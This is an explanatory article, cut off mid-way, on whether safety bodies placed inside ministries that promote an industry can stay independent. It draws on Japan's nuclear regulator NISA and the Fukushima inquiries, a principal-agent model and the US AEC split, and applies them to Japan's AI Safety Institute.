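# Safety regulators inside ministries that promote an industry: from Japan's nuclear regulator NISA to AI safety institutes

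## What does it mean to house a safety body in a promoting ministry?

A promoting ministry is one whose duties include making an industry grow. Some governments put the body responsible for that industry's safety inside the same ministry or an agency that answers to it. This keeps the safety staff close to people who know the technology, but it also puts a minister who wants the industry to grow in charge of the people who may have to stop its projects.

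The best-known case is Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). From 2001 to 2012 it was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, three reactor cores overheated, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped. Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed an independent commission, known as NAIIC. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, complained in the report that one bureaucracy had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

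Japan founded an AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. Its secretariat is in the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), which was called the Information-technology Promotion Agency in English until June 2026. IPA is under METI and, for some purposes, the Digital Agency, according to slides that the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) published in July. The AI institute is therefore under the same ministry that used to contain the nuclear regulator. How much this resemblance matters depends on what each body can do and exactly how it is tied to the ministry.

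### Regulators and institutes

A regulator is a public body that can bind firms by licence, order or penalty. NISA was a regulator that checked and approved power companies' plans to build or dismantle plants, ran regular safety tests at existing ones and monitored the handling of radioactive waste, according to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear matters, listed what such a regulator needs in its *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), a review of NISA by senior regulators from other countries. The list included the power to enter a site at any time, to demand information even when it is a trade secret, and to suspend or revoke a licence.

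An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to bind firms. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes its role as supporting public and private efforts. Its staff study evaluation methods, coordinate with institutes abroad and write guides. One guide, which companies are free to ignore, covers red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points.

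Pressure from a promoting ministry can stop a nuclear regulator from ordering a plant to close. An AI safety institute cannot give such orders, so pressure would have to affect choices such as which systems the staff test, how bluntly they write, or whether a report comes out before or after a product launch. The stakes of any single decision are lower, but outsiders would also find the interference harder to notice.

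### Four ties to a ministry

A safety body described as "under" a ministry may be tied to it through its legal mandate, chain of command, funding or staff careers. It can have one of these ties without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

A body's legal mandate is the list of duties that a statute gives it. These duties can conflict, as they would if the law required a driving school both to fill its courses and to decide who passes the driving test. Each time the school rightly failed a learner, it would make its courses harder to fill. On paper, NISA itself did not have such conflicting duties. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* lists its functions as nuclear safety, industrial safety (explosives, high-pressure gas, mines) and international cooperation on those subjects. The duty to promote nuclear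 power belonged to the ministry that housed it.

The chain of command determines who can instruct the staff, overrule them or replace their chief. A hospital hygiene nurse may be responsible only for hygiene and still report to the surgeon whose operations she sometimes has to cancel. NISA was in a similar position because it used authority delegated by the METI minister, who was also responsible for energy supply.

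A ministry can influence a safety body's work through its funding, without giving any instructions. The safety body normally sends its budget request through the ministry, where inspectors compete for funds with the programmes that promote the industry. A house surveyor who gets most of her work through one estate agent's recommendations is in a similar position. The agent never tells her what to write, but if her reports keep stopping sales, she will notice that she is getting less work.

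Of the ties between a regulator and its ministry, careers are the least likely to appear on an organisation chart. An official who is due to return to the ministry after a few years at the regulator may be honest and still hesitate to rule against the ministry's interests. Kurokawa, in his message introducing the National Diet of Japan report, described a bureaucratic mindset in which an official's first duty is to defend the interests of his organisation. If officials expect to spend their working lives in the ministry, they may see the ministry as that organisation even while posted to the regulator. A no-return rule, which bars officials who move to the regulator from going back to the promoting ministry, addresses this tie but not the other three.

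### Dual mandate and regulatory capture

Arguments about Fukushima often mention dual mandates and regulatory capture together. A dual mandate is one body's legal duty both to promote an activity and to keep it safe. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. Anyone can check for a dual mandate by reading the statute, but establishing capture requires evidence of what the regulator did or failed to do.

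A dual mandate and regulatory capture can each exist without the other. A harbour authority that must both attract shipping and keep it safe has a dual mandate, but it is not captured if it closes the port in every bad storm, regardless of what the shipping lines want. A food inspectorate whose only duty is safety could still end up serving the large slaughterhouses, without any ministry asking it to, if its inspectors all trained there and still rely on those companies for technical data.

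On these definitions METI had the dual mandate and NISA, strictly, did not. NAIIC's finding of capture concerned a separate problem, the relationship between NISA and TEPCO, a private company, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The two problems may well have reinforced each other, since a regulator under an industry-minded minister has less reason to confront industry. But they need different remedies, because moving a regulator out of the promoting ministry does not by itself help inspectors who know less about a plant than its owner does.

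### Four Japanese legal forms

In Japan, how much control a ministry can have over a safety body depends a good deal on the body's legal form. The basic statute, the *National Government Organization Act* (1948, in Japanese Law Translation's English version), recognises ministries, commissions and agencies, and makes commissions and agencies "external organs" of a ministry. These organs have their own heads and are separate from the ministry's ordinary bureaus, but they remain part of the ministry.

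An agency inside a ministry is the closest of the four forms. Its director-general supervises its staff but has to ask the minister to issue any new ministerial order the agency needs. METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE) has this form. NISA was one level further down. The IAEA reviewers described it as a "special agency attached to ANRE", and ANRE's work included promoting nuclear energy.

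An incorporated administrative agency stands outside the ministry and has its own legal personality. The Japanese name, *dokuritsu gyōsei hōjin*, literally means "independent administrative corporation", and the word "independent" is half right. The Cabinet Secretariat's *List of Incorporated Administrative Agencies* (2019), which places IPA under METI, describes bodies with wide discretion in their daily work, where a minister may step in directly only when it is absolutely necessary or a statute provides for it. The minister's hold is on the goals. Under the *Act on General Rules for Incorporated Administrative Agencies* (1999), also from Japanese Law Translation, the minister:

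- appoints the president and can dismiss one whose poor work has damaged the agency's results;
- sets objectives for a period of three to five years, in the case of agencies of IPA's type;
- approves the agency's plan for meeting them, including the budget;
- evaluates performance every year and can order improvements;
- reviews, before the period ends, whether the agency should go on existing.

The president appoints the employees. This matters for J-AISI because IPA is its host agency, the organisation that employs the institute's staff and holds its budget.

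An advisory council studies and deliberates. Japanese officials call it a *hachijō iinkai*, or Article 8 commission, after the article of the 1948 act that provides for it; Pharma Japan's *Sanjo-iinkai; Article 3-based commission* (2011) gives both this term and its Article 3 counterpart. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which worked alongside NISA, was this kind of body, although after 2001 it sat in the Cabinet Office, which the 1948 act does not cover. Though advisory, it could require reports from NISA, it double-checked NISA's licensing reviews, and it wrote safety guides that NISA used as licensing criteria. But the METI minister, who had to consider the commission's opinion, issued the licences.

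An Article 3 commission (*sanjō iinkai*) is an administrative commission with its own legal powers, set up under Article 3 of the 1948 act or on the same model. Its chairperson supervises its staff, it can issue its own rules where a statute allows, and only a statute can abolish it. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which replaced NISA, is such a commission, attached to the Ministry of the Environment. Article 3 status is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds, because ANRE, the promoting agency, also appears as an Article 3 body in the Japanese Law Translation text, and the article on making rules applies to agencies as well as commissions. A commission's protection from its ministry comes mostly from the separate law that creates it, so two commissions of the same form can differ greatly in practice.

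### "Effective separation" in the nuclear treaty

Article 8(2) of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each member state to take suitable measures to keep its regulator's functions in "effective separation" from those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Under Article 8(1), the state must also give the regulator adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The treaty applies only to land-based civil nuclear plants.

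The treaty's wording leaves governments a lot of room. It requires them to separate functions, and two offices in one ministry can have different functions, so a government can keep its regulator under the promoting minister and still claim to comply. The word "effective" supports a stricter reading, since a separation would hardly be effective if the regulator gave way whenever the minister objected. But the treaty defines only "nuclear installation", "regulatory body" and "licence", not "effective separation". It also has no rule on whom the regulator's chief should report to or where its officials may work after they leave. The regulator's funding must be adequate, but it may come through the promoting ministry.

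Article 2 defines a regulatory body as any body with the legal authority to grant licences, which complicates the Japanese case. If NISA was the regulatory body, its functions were at least distinct from ANRE's. But the METI minister formally held the licensing authority. If the minister was the regulatory body, one office was responsible for both regulation and promotion, and it is hard to see what kept them apart.

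Nobody can take a government to court under the treaty over such a point. According to its preamble, the treaty is an "incentive Convention" that commits states to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards. Governments report on how they have carried out their obligations, and the other members review the reports in confidential debates at meetings held at least every three years. States that disagree about what an article means must consult each other at such a meeting.

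In June 2007, before the accident, ten experts from nine countries and IAEA staff spent six days in Japan reviewing NISA against the IAEA's safety standard, under which a regulator should be "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear technology. The team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of ANRE, and suggested only that Japanese law could reflect this more clearly. They noted that the law required the METI minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. The finding deserves limited weight because the review was, by its own description, neither an inspection nor an audit, and because the conclusion about independence concerned only ANRE and left open whether NISA was independent of the minister above them both.

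According to Eco-Business' *Japan's nuclear regulatory reform may be easier said than done*, people in Japan and at the IAEA had repeatedly voiced doubts about NISA's independence since 2001. These doubts are hard to reconcile with the 2007 conclusion, even given the suggestion about clearer law. After the accident, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, told a meeting of ministers that regulators must be "genuinely independent". That phrase is stronger than the treaty's but no better defined.

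### Timeline

- January 2001: A reorganisation of central government turns the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) into METI and creates NISA within ANRE. NISA starts with 260 people, about 90 of them from the former Science and Technology Agency. The mixture of duties is older than NISA, as the IAEA history makes clear: reforms that began in 1978 had already given MITI's minister the licensing of commercial reactors.
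- March 2011: The Fukushima Daiichi accident begins on 11 March. By June the government wants NISA out of METI, in response, The Japan Times reports, to a call from the IAEA for a more independent regulator.
- September 2012: The NRA replaces NISA, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* records, and nuclear safety regulation leaves METI.
- February 2024: Japan founds J-AISI, with its secretariat in IPA.

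## What went wrong when NISA was part of METI?

Four episodes between 2000 and 2011 show how NISA worked inside METI. Parliament's NAIIC and the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the Cabinet set up in May 2011, both examined the agency's record and reported in July 2012. The Cabinet committee's *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012) and NAIIC's report agree on many of the facts but disagree about how independent NISA was.

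One way to test the effect of NISA's placement in METI is to imagine that the agency had kept the same staff, budget and laws but answered to a minister with no stake in nuclear power. If it would still have acted as it did, its ties to METI were not the main cause.

### The falsified inspection records, 2000 to 2002

In 2000 a whistleblower told MITI that inspection records at TEPCO were false. NISA took over the case when the agency opened in 2001. Officials were slow to follow up the report, and they disclosed the whistleblower's name to TEPCO. The falsification became public only in 2002.

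NISA therefore knew of the allegation for more than a year before the public did. Disclosing the informant's name to the company also gave workers who learned of it a good reason to keep quiet. Inspectors cannot watch every repair, so they depend on workers to report what they see.

Of the four ties, careers come closest to explaining this. Officials could hope for retirement jobs at the utilities, so they had a reason not to embarrass a possible employer. But those jobs tied officials to the companies, and moving NISA out of METI would not have broken that tie. As the promoter of nuclear power, METI also had a motive to keep the matter quiet, but this doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

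The scandal also changed what NISA paid attention to. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Investigation Committee's final report, describes the effect on probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), a calculation of how likely various chains of failures are to damage a reactor's core. Operators had been including PSAs in the safety review that each plant underwent every ten years. After parliament passed a law with tougher penalties in 2002, NISA made these reviews compulsory but stopped evaluating the PSAs in them. Operators kept doing PSAs voluntarily, and inspectors confirmed that the reviews had followed the operators' own plans.

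NISA became better at catching false paperwork but learned less about how a reactor might fail. One NISA official told the committee he had worried at the time that the government was losing its chance to examine the calculations directly. Dr Kondo, who had chaired the government's subcommittee on nuclear safety regulation, said NISA's staff were completely preoccupied with restoring the credibility of regulation, including whether to go through all the welding records again and whether to attend inspections in person.

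An agency outside the ministry might have finished the original inquiry faster, because it would have had less to lose from a scandal in the industry the ministry promoted. But separation would have done little to protect the informant, who needed a confidentiality rule and officials willing to follow it.

### The emergency zones, 2006

Japan's emergency plans covered the area within 8 to 10 kilometres of a nuclear plant. That distance was based on the assumption that the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor, would stay intact and that only noble gases and iodine would leak out. Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) studies had already estimated that a severe accident could release more than this.

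The IAEA was meanwhile preparing a guide that set two zones around large reactors. In the inner zone, of 3 to 5 kilometres, residents would leave as soon as the core was damaged or about to be, if possible before any release of radioactive material. In the outer zone, of up to 30 kilometres, the authorities would measure radiation and move people out where necessary. On 29 March 2006 a working group of the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), the advisory body in the Cabinet Office, began to discuss adopting the inner zone in Japan.

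NISA objected strongly, telling the working group that a large release was extremely unlikely in Japan and would not last long, so there was no need to plan to evacuate everyone within 5 kilometres immediately. It also argued that the change would make residents consider moving house and would suggest that the existing plans were inadequate. According to emails quoted in The Japan Times' *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012), NISA warned that wider zones "could cause social unrest and increase popular anxiety".

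NISA's head at the time, Kenkichi Hirose, made the same case in person. NSC member Shizuyo Kusumi told the Investigation Committee that, at a working lunch on 25 May 2006, Hirose said to the commission, "Don't wake a sleeping child". He argued that the public had only just recovered its confidence after the 1999 accident at a fuel plant owned by JCO. Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NISA boss opposed widening nuke plant emergency response zones* also reports his opposition. The guide the NSC eventually issued said that early evacuation could be effective in some circumstances, and it mentioned the inner zone only in an appendix.

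Sources disagree about how much NISA was responsible for this. The Japan Times concluded that the NSC's inaction apparently resulted from NISA's repeated complaints. The Investigation Committee found that the NSC had rejected the argument about public fear but had doubts of its own. An inner zone works only if operators have agreed in advance which plant conditions trigger which level of alarm. Japan had no such system, and the IAEA published its own examples only on 17 March 2011, six days after the Fukushima accident began. In its *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the committee attributed the outcome to "coordination between NISA and the NSC".

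Sources also disagree about the 30-kilometre zone. A news report, *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents*, states that the working group wanted to scrap the old zone and adopt the IAEA's standards. But the Investigation Committee, which interviewed members of the group, found that the 30-kilometre zone rarely came up. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Gov't nuclear commission failed to expand antidisaster zone in 2006* adds that the NSC's own secretariat had told the panel that the existing zone left "sufficient leeway". NISA's responsibility is therefore doubtful for the 30-kilometre zone, though it is clear for the 5-kilometre one.

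Poor preparation hampered the evacuation. The government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave at 21:23 on 11 March, and extended the order to 10 kilometres at 5:44 the next morning. According to the National Diet of Japan report, only 20 per cent of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the first order came. Some people moved several times, and some moved into areas with high radiation. A zone drawn in 2006 would not have prevented all this, but it would have given local authorities a reason to rehearse a fast evacuation.

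Here, METI's legal mandate influenced NISA through the chain of command. NISA's only duty was safety, yet its head based his argument on public acceptance of nuclear power, as a promoter would. In the same period, staged public meetings were held to win over local people. He may not have needed an instruction from the minister, since an agency head whose superior wants plants to keep running can work out for himself which proposals will be unwelcome.

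But others outside METI also wanted to keep people calm. In April 2007 an association of prefectures with nuclear plants asked the NSC to change the wording of the appendix, so that nobody would think their evacuation drills followed the new concept. After an earthquake caused a fire at a TEPCO plant in 2007, NISA drafted guidance on nuclear accidents that coincide with natural disasters. Other national agencies and local governments criticised the draft, and in October 2010 NISA fell back on the existing plans.

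Separating NISA from METI would, on its own, more plausibly have changed the result in this episode than in the other three. It would probably have removed the most determined opponent of the inner zone, although the NSC might still have waited for the alarm system.

### The seismic and tsunami re-check, 2006 to 2011

In September 2006 the NSC completed a new guide to designing nuclear plants against earthquakes, after more than five years of work. NISA told operators to check their existing plants against it, a process called the back-check. The following July an earthquake off Niigata caused the fire at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Because of that experience, the interim reports dealt with ground shaking and the strength of important buildings, and left tsunami for the final report. The final report was still outstanding when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi.

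NAIIC found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They also knew that a wave larger than the official estimate could disable the seawater pumps and so damage the core. NISA knew that TEPCO had no measures against this but gave the company no specific instructions.

NISA handled the earthquake reinforcements in much the same way. It knew the plant needed strengthening to meet the new guide, but said TEPCO should act on its own initiative. By March 2011 TEPCO had done none of the required work on Units 1 to 3, the reactors whose cores later melted. NAIIC called NISA's attitude "tacit consent" to the delay. According to The Japan Times, NISA spokesman Hidehiko Nishiyama admitted after the accident that the agency had failed to make sure TEPCO was ready for a tsunami.

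In NISA's defence, the Investigation Committee interviewed several seismologists and found that their profession had been divided over the danger. In July 2002 a government body for earthquake research had warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. In 2006 a report for the government's disaster council left such earthquakes out of its planning. TEPCO estimated that a tsunami higher than its plant was designed for had around a one in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, and concluded that the risk was not high.

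Over forty years of operation, that figure comes to a chance of about 0.4 per cent for a single plant, and an operator who accepts that chance should at least have a plan for flooding. Although scientific doubt about the size of the wave was a reason to hesitate before ordering a higher sea wall, it was a poor reason to go without cheaper precautions, such as keeping spare batteries above the flood line.

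A better explanation is that the law did not require operators to bring old plants up to new standards, so NISA relied on their cooperation with the back-check. In April 2010 a panel of staff from NISA and its technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), wrote a report that discussed the legal side of upgrading existing reactors. NISA had therefore recognized the gap in the law, but only nine years after the agency was set up.

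New rules would have interfered with TEPCO's plants and weakened its position in lawsuits, according to NAIIC, and the company drew out negotiations with the regulators through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the industry's association. METI's mandate may have added to the pressure, since the ministry wanted reactors running and a strict deadline could have kept them shut. But the evidence for TEPCO's influence is much more direct than the evidence for METI's.

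Separating NISA from METI would probably not have changed this outcome by itself, because NISA would still have had the same law and the same opponent. The NSC was already outside METI and was no quicker. Its former chairman, Atsuyuki Suzuki, told the Investigation Committee that the back-checks had kept the NSC too busy to reconsider how the state should regulate severe accidents.

### The American order known as B.5.b

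After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site to explosions and fire, for example after an aircraft crash. Section B.5.b of the order, dated 25 February 2002, required operators to do this in three phases: get equipment and staff ready, then find ways to keep the spent fuel pools cool, and then do the same for the reactor core and its containment.

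Although B.5.b was a security measure, it was also useful against a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. Its equipment and procedures had to work when a plant had lost its normal systems, as Fukushima Daiichi had after the tsunami. Nils Diaz, a former chairman of the NRC, said in October 2011 that similar measures would have helped the operators deal with the blackout and cool the cores and fuel pools. NAIIC said that if NISA had passed the measures on and TEPCO had adopted them, the accident "may have been preventable".

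The phrase "passed on" needs some care, because NISA never had the text of B.5.b. The Investigation Committee reconstructed what the agency did have:

- March 2006: a deputy head of NISA, Shin Aoyama, visits the NRC and learns about American work on aircraft crashes. NISA receives the presentation material in January 2007.
- September 2007: the NRC releases a draft rule that makes the purpose of B.5.b public, including the protection of core cooling and fuel pools.
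- May 2008: another deputy head, Akira Fukushima, attends a briefing at the NRC. He recalled that the Americans had allowed no notes or recordings. NISA then asks for the text and the NRC refuses.
- March 2009: the NRC puts similar requirements into its ordinary safety rules. NISA announces that it will study the subject.
- January 2011: NISA settles on a step-by-step plan towards regulation, and in March it asks the NRC for another meeting.

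An agreement with the NRC also restricted what NISA could do with some of the information it held. NISA could therefore have told operators little until the autumn of 2007. After that it could have pointed them to a public American document, and after March 2009, two years before the accident, to a finished rule.

NISA officials gave the committee several reasons for the pace. They thought a terrorist attack was less likely in Japan than in the United States. They wanted a system for protecting secrets before they involved the operators, and they had too few people for the work. The subject also stayed on the security side of the agency. The official in charge of severe-accident measures said he had never thought of bringing in equipment from outside a plant, and that he understood its value only during the first two days of the accident. Kondo, by then chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission,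 thought NISA should at least have shared what it knew with its own safety staff.

The funding tie may have contributed to NISA's staff shortage, but the Investigation Committee described small staffs as a problem across the Japanese administration. Separation alone would not have added staff or given NISA access to the American files. A well-staffed regulator might have noticed that a plan for aircraft crashes would also work for floods, but that supports hiring more engineers as much as it supports putting the regulator under a different minister.

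### Where the two inquiries disagree

NAIIC was harsher, calling NISA's independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear power and the operators "a mockery". It said that a lack of expertise led to regulatory capture, and that captured regulators then postponed new rules or let operators apply them voluntarily. In its account, creating NISA inside METI made the problem worse. NAIIC also warned that renaming institutions would solve nothing, and it set criteria for a new regulator. Its chairman, Kurokawa, later co-wrote an article that blamed the disaster on governance rather than engineering.

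The Investigation Committee was milder about NISA's formal position. Although NISA was part of METI's energy agency, the committee judged that its independence was "practically ensured" because the NSC checked its work. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's own account of 2006, when NISA campaigned against a proposal from the NSC. The NSC also had only about 100 secretariat staff and struggled to do more than follow NISA from one urgent case to the next.

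The same committee was much more critical of NISA's staffing. It found that NISA was "not independent in terms of personnel management", because METI rotated most of the agency's officials under ministry-wide rules. Its list of requirements for a new regulator began with independence and transparency. The committee therefore disagreed with NAIIC less than the two phrases suggest. NAIIC thought that NISA had lost its independence to both the ministry and the companies, while the Investigation Committee thought that the agency had enough formal independence but was too stretched and too dependent on borrowed staff to use it.

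NAIIC had better access to some of the evidence. It spent more than 900 hours on hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, and had to use parliament's legal powers to get documents that NISA had failed to hand over after several requests. But one of its best-known examples seems to predate NISA. NAIIC wrote that NISA had told operators they need not consider a station blackout, and had then asked them to write the justification. The Investigation Committee describes what looks like the same request, but places it in the early 1990s and believes it came from the NSC's secretariat, then in the Science and Technology Agency. If so, the case is good evidence that regulators relied on operators, but very weak evidence against METI.

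### Expertise, rotation, operators' knowledge and the law

NISA's expertise was weak in large part because of how the agency spent its time. In April 2001, fewer than half of its 625 staff worked on nuclear safety. Its leaders also had to deal with industrial accidents, and a faulty gas water heater could take up the director-general's day. The agency then had to deal with the falsification scandal of 2002, a burst pipe at the Mihama plant in 2004, earthquakes in 2005 and 2007, and more falsified records in 2006. A study group on using risk calculations in regulation stopped work in November 2006 and did not resume until September 2010. This overload helps explain the slow re-check and the handling of B.5.b, but it explains less about the emergency zones, which NISA took the time to oppose.

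Short rotations made it harder to build expertise, and here the rival explanation overlaps with one of the four ties. METI officials usually changed posts every two or three years, and officials at NISA did too because they belonged to the ministry. IAEA reviewers warned in 2007 that this was too short for staff to develop the skills they needed. NISA invited the reviewers back for February 2010, then postponed the visit, and had not sent a new invitation by the time of the accident. A separate regulator could have written its own staffing rules, but it would have had to choose to do so, because government-wide policy also encouraged varied careers and discouraged long stays in one post.

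The explanation that operators knew more than their regulators best fits the blackout case of the early 1990s, when companies drafted parts of the report meant to assess their plants. NISA did not always depend on operators this way. When Hokkaido Electric submitted its severe-accident plans for a new reactor at Tomari, NISA had JNES carry out a separate PSA and compared the two before reporting to the NSC in October 2008. The important tsunami warnings came from seismologists, and NISA could read them as easily as TEPCO could, but it had difficulty acting on them.

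The legal gap is the strongest rival explanation for the re-check, because moving NISA to another ministry would not have filled it. Asking parliament for the power to require upgrades at old plants would also have been politically awkward, because the regulator had spent years telling residents that those plants were safe. Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's head at the time of the accident, told the Investigation Committee how hard it was to discuss severe accidents with local communities, where officials were expected to say that a plant was safe. Suzuki, who had led the NSC from outside METI, described the same deference to local feeling. Regulators and companies shared the belief that severe accidents could not happen in Japan, and NISA would have held it in any other ministry too.

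The entries in the last column of the table below are judgements about what would have changed if NISA had been moved out of METI with the same staff, budget and laws. They are based on the evidence above and are not findings of either inquiry.

| Episode | Tie most likely at work | Main rival explanation | Would separation alone have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified inspection records, 2000–2002 | Careers, mainly through retirement jobs in the utilities | Officials' closeness to TEPCO | Perhaps a faster inquiry, but little protection for the informant |
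| Emergency zones, 2006 | METI's mandate, through the chain of command | The NSC's own doubts and the lack of agreed alarm levels | Plausibly for the 5 km zone, doubtful for the 30 km zone |
| Seismic and tsunami re-check, 2006–2011 | METI's mandate, on weak evidence | No legal duty to upgrade old plants, and resistance from TEPCO | Probably not |
| B.5.b, 2006–2011 | Funding and careers, through staff shortages and rotation | American secrecy, and poor communication between security and safety staff | Unlikely without more specialists |

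## Does separating safety from promotion make an industry safer?

NISA's history suggests that sharing a minister with an industry's promoters can weaken a safety body, but it is only one case. Economists have also modelled how an agency divides its effort between two duties. The United States has tried some form of separation between safety and promotion in nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation, with mixed results.

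### Why an agency may neglect one of its duties

Economists often describe delegated work as involving a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to drill the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking, which the test does not measure. A fixed salary may then serve the pupils better than a bonus, even if the test is accurate.

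How badly the bonus works depends on whether the tasks are substitutes or complements. Two tasks are substitutes if doing more of one makes it harder to do more of the other, and complements if it makes it easier. When the tasks are substitutes and the principal can measure only one, the principal can strengthen the incentive for the unmeasured task only by cutting the reward for the measured one. When they are complements, a larger reward for the measured task leads the agent to do more of both.

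Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this reasoning to American federal agencies. Congress can pressure an agency by calling its head to an unpleasant hearing, cutting its budget or taking away part of its jurisdiction, though it cannot pay the agency a bonus. Biber expected agencies to do too little about any goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. He stressed that this can happen even when no industry has captured the agency and the agency's officials share Congress's goals.

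Safety seems to be a goal of this kind. A ministry can count the reactors it helped to open more easily than the accidents its inspectors prevented, since a few years without an accident may be luck.

Officials' careers can produce a similar result. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, modelled officials who work hard partly to build a reputation, and concluded that having several missions weakens their incentives. The problem is worse if outsiders are unsure which mission the agency is pursuing. An official at a body with one clear job can expect some credit for doing it well, but if the body has two jobs, outsiders may not know whether a slow licence reflects care or incompetence.

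Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. They concluded that each task should belong to one worker, and that one worker should have the tasks hardest to measure and the other the easiest. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the rest. For a government, this is an argument for a separate safety body. But the economists deliberately left complementary tasks out of this part of their model, and complementarity is the main reason for keeping safety and promotion together. They also acknowledged that some tasks cannot be separated, as when the same worker has to be both fast and careful.

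### A worked example

Suppose an agency chooses how much effort to put into promotion, p, and safety, s. Neither can be below zero. The agency picks the amounts that make this expression as large as possible:

1.0p + 0.4s − (p² + s² + 2gps)/2

The terms 1.0p and 0.4s are the agency's rewards, such as praise, budget and promotions. Its political masters reward promotion two and a half times as strongly as safety. The part in brackets, divided by two, is the burden of the effort. The number g describes how the two tasks interact. If g is positive, they compete, perhaps because the same engineers have to do both. If g is negative, knowledge from one task helps with the other, since an engineer who helped develop a reactor may know where it is likely to fail.

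The agency increases each kind of effort until the added burden of one more unit equals the added reward. This gives p + gs = 1 for promotion and s + gp = 0.4 for safety. Together, these equations give s = (0.4 − g)/(1 − g²).

With g = 0.5, the formula gives a safety effort of about −0.13. Effort cannot be negative, so the agency does no safety work and sets p at 1. A separate safety agency with the same reward maximises only 0.4s − s²/2, so it chooses s = 0.4 whatever the value of g.

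| Value of g | Relation between the tasks | Promotion in a joint agency | Safety in a joint agency | Safety in a separate agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | They compete | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | Neither affects the other | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | They share knowledge | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Separation therefore increases safety effort when g is positive and reduces it when g is negative. In the joint agency, safety work stops once g reaches 0.4, the reward for safety divided by the reward for promotion.

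A government could also keep the agency whole and change the rewards. With g = 0.5, doubling the reward for safety to 0.8 would raise safety effort to 0.4, as much as a separate agency would provide, while promotion effort would fall to 0.8. If safety is too hard to measure to reward more strongly, the government could halve the reward for promotion instead. Safety effort would then rise only to 0.2, and promotion effort would fall to 0.4. As with the teacher's bonus, weakening the reward for measured work protects the unmeasured task but greatly reduces useful measured work.

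The result for the separate agency depends on several assumptions. The example generously gives the agency its own staff, so safety and promotion no longer compete for engineers' time. A government that divided its existing staff between two offices would not get this benefit. The example also keeps the agency's reward at 0.4. In practice the reward might rise, because outsiders would judge the agency's chief on safety alone, or fall, because a small safety body may have few allies when ministers set the budget. Finally, where the tasks share knowledge, the example assumes that the split loses all of it, although the two agencies could exchange data or lend each other staff.

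More effort by a regulator also does not necessarily make an industry safer. NISA worked very hard after the 2002 scandal, but much of that work was paperwork. The example leaves out companies, so it cannot show a regulator that depends on an operator for information. It also leaves out laws that might forbid the agency to act. It is useful mainly for showing that separation can make people safer in one industry and waste expertise in another. Which of these happens in a particular industry depends on g, which nobody can determine by reading a statute.

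### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed nuclear power in the United States and regulated its safety. Critics argued that the conflict between these duties made it a poor safety regulator. Biber recounts that Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and development to what later became the Department of Energy. This was the most complete separation of the three American cases, because the NRC had its own commissioners and did not answer to a department that promoted nuclear power.

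In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the NRC regulated. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and a new law can change a body's mandate and chain of command immediately without changing the habits of the people who work there.

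The accident is still poor evidence that the split failed. The AEC allowed the plant's construction and the NRC licensed its operation, so both had a part in the outcome. No one can know, either, whether American reactors would have done better or worse if the AEC had stayed whole.

The NRC's later conduct gives the split some support. Its B.5.b order of 2002 required work from every operator in the country, and a body responsible for the industry's growth might have been slower to issue it. But the order followed the attacks of September 2001, when almost any American regulator would have come under pressure to act. At most, the case shows that a separate regulator can impose costly requirements and may also go on thinking like a promoter for some years.

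### Breaking up the Minerals Management Service

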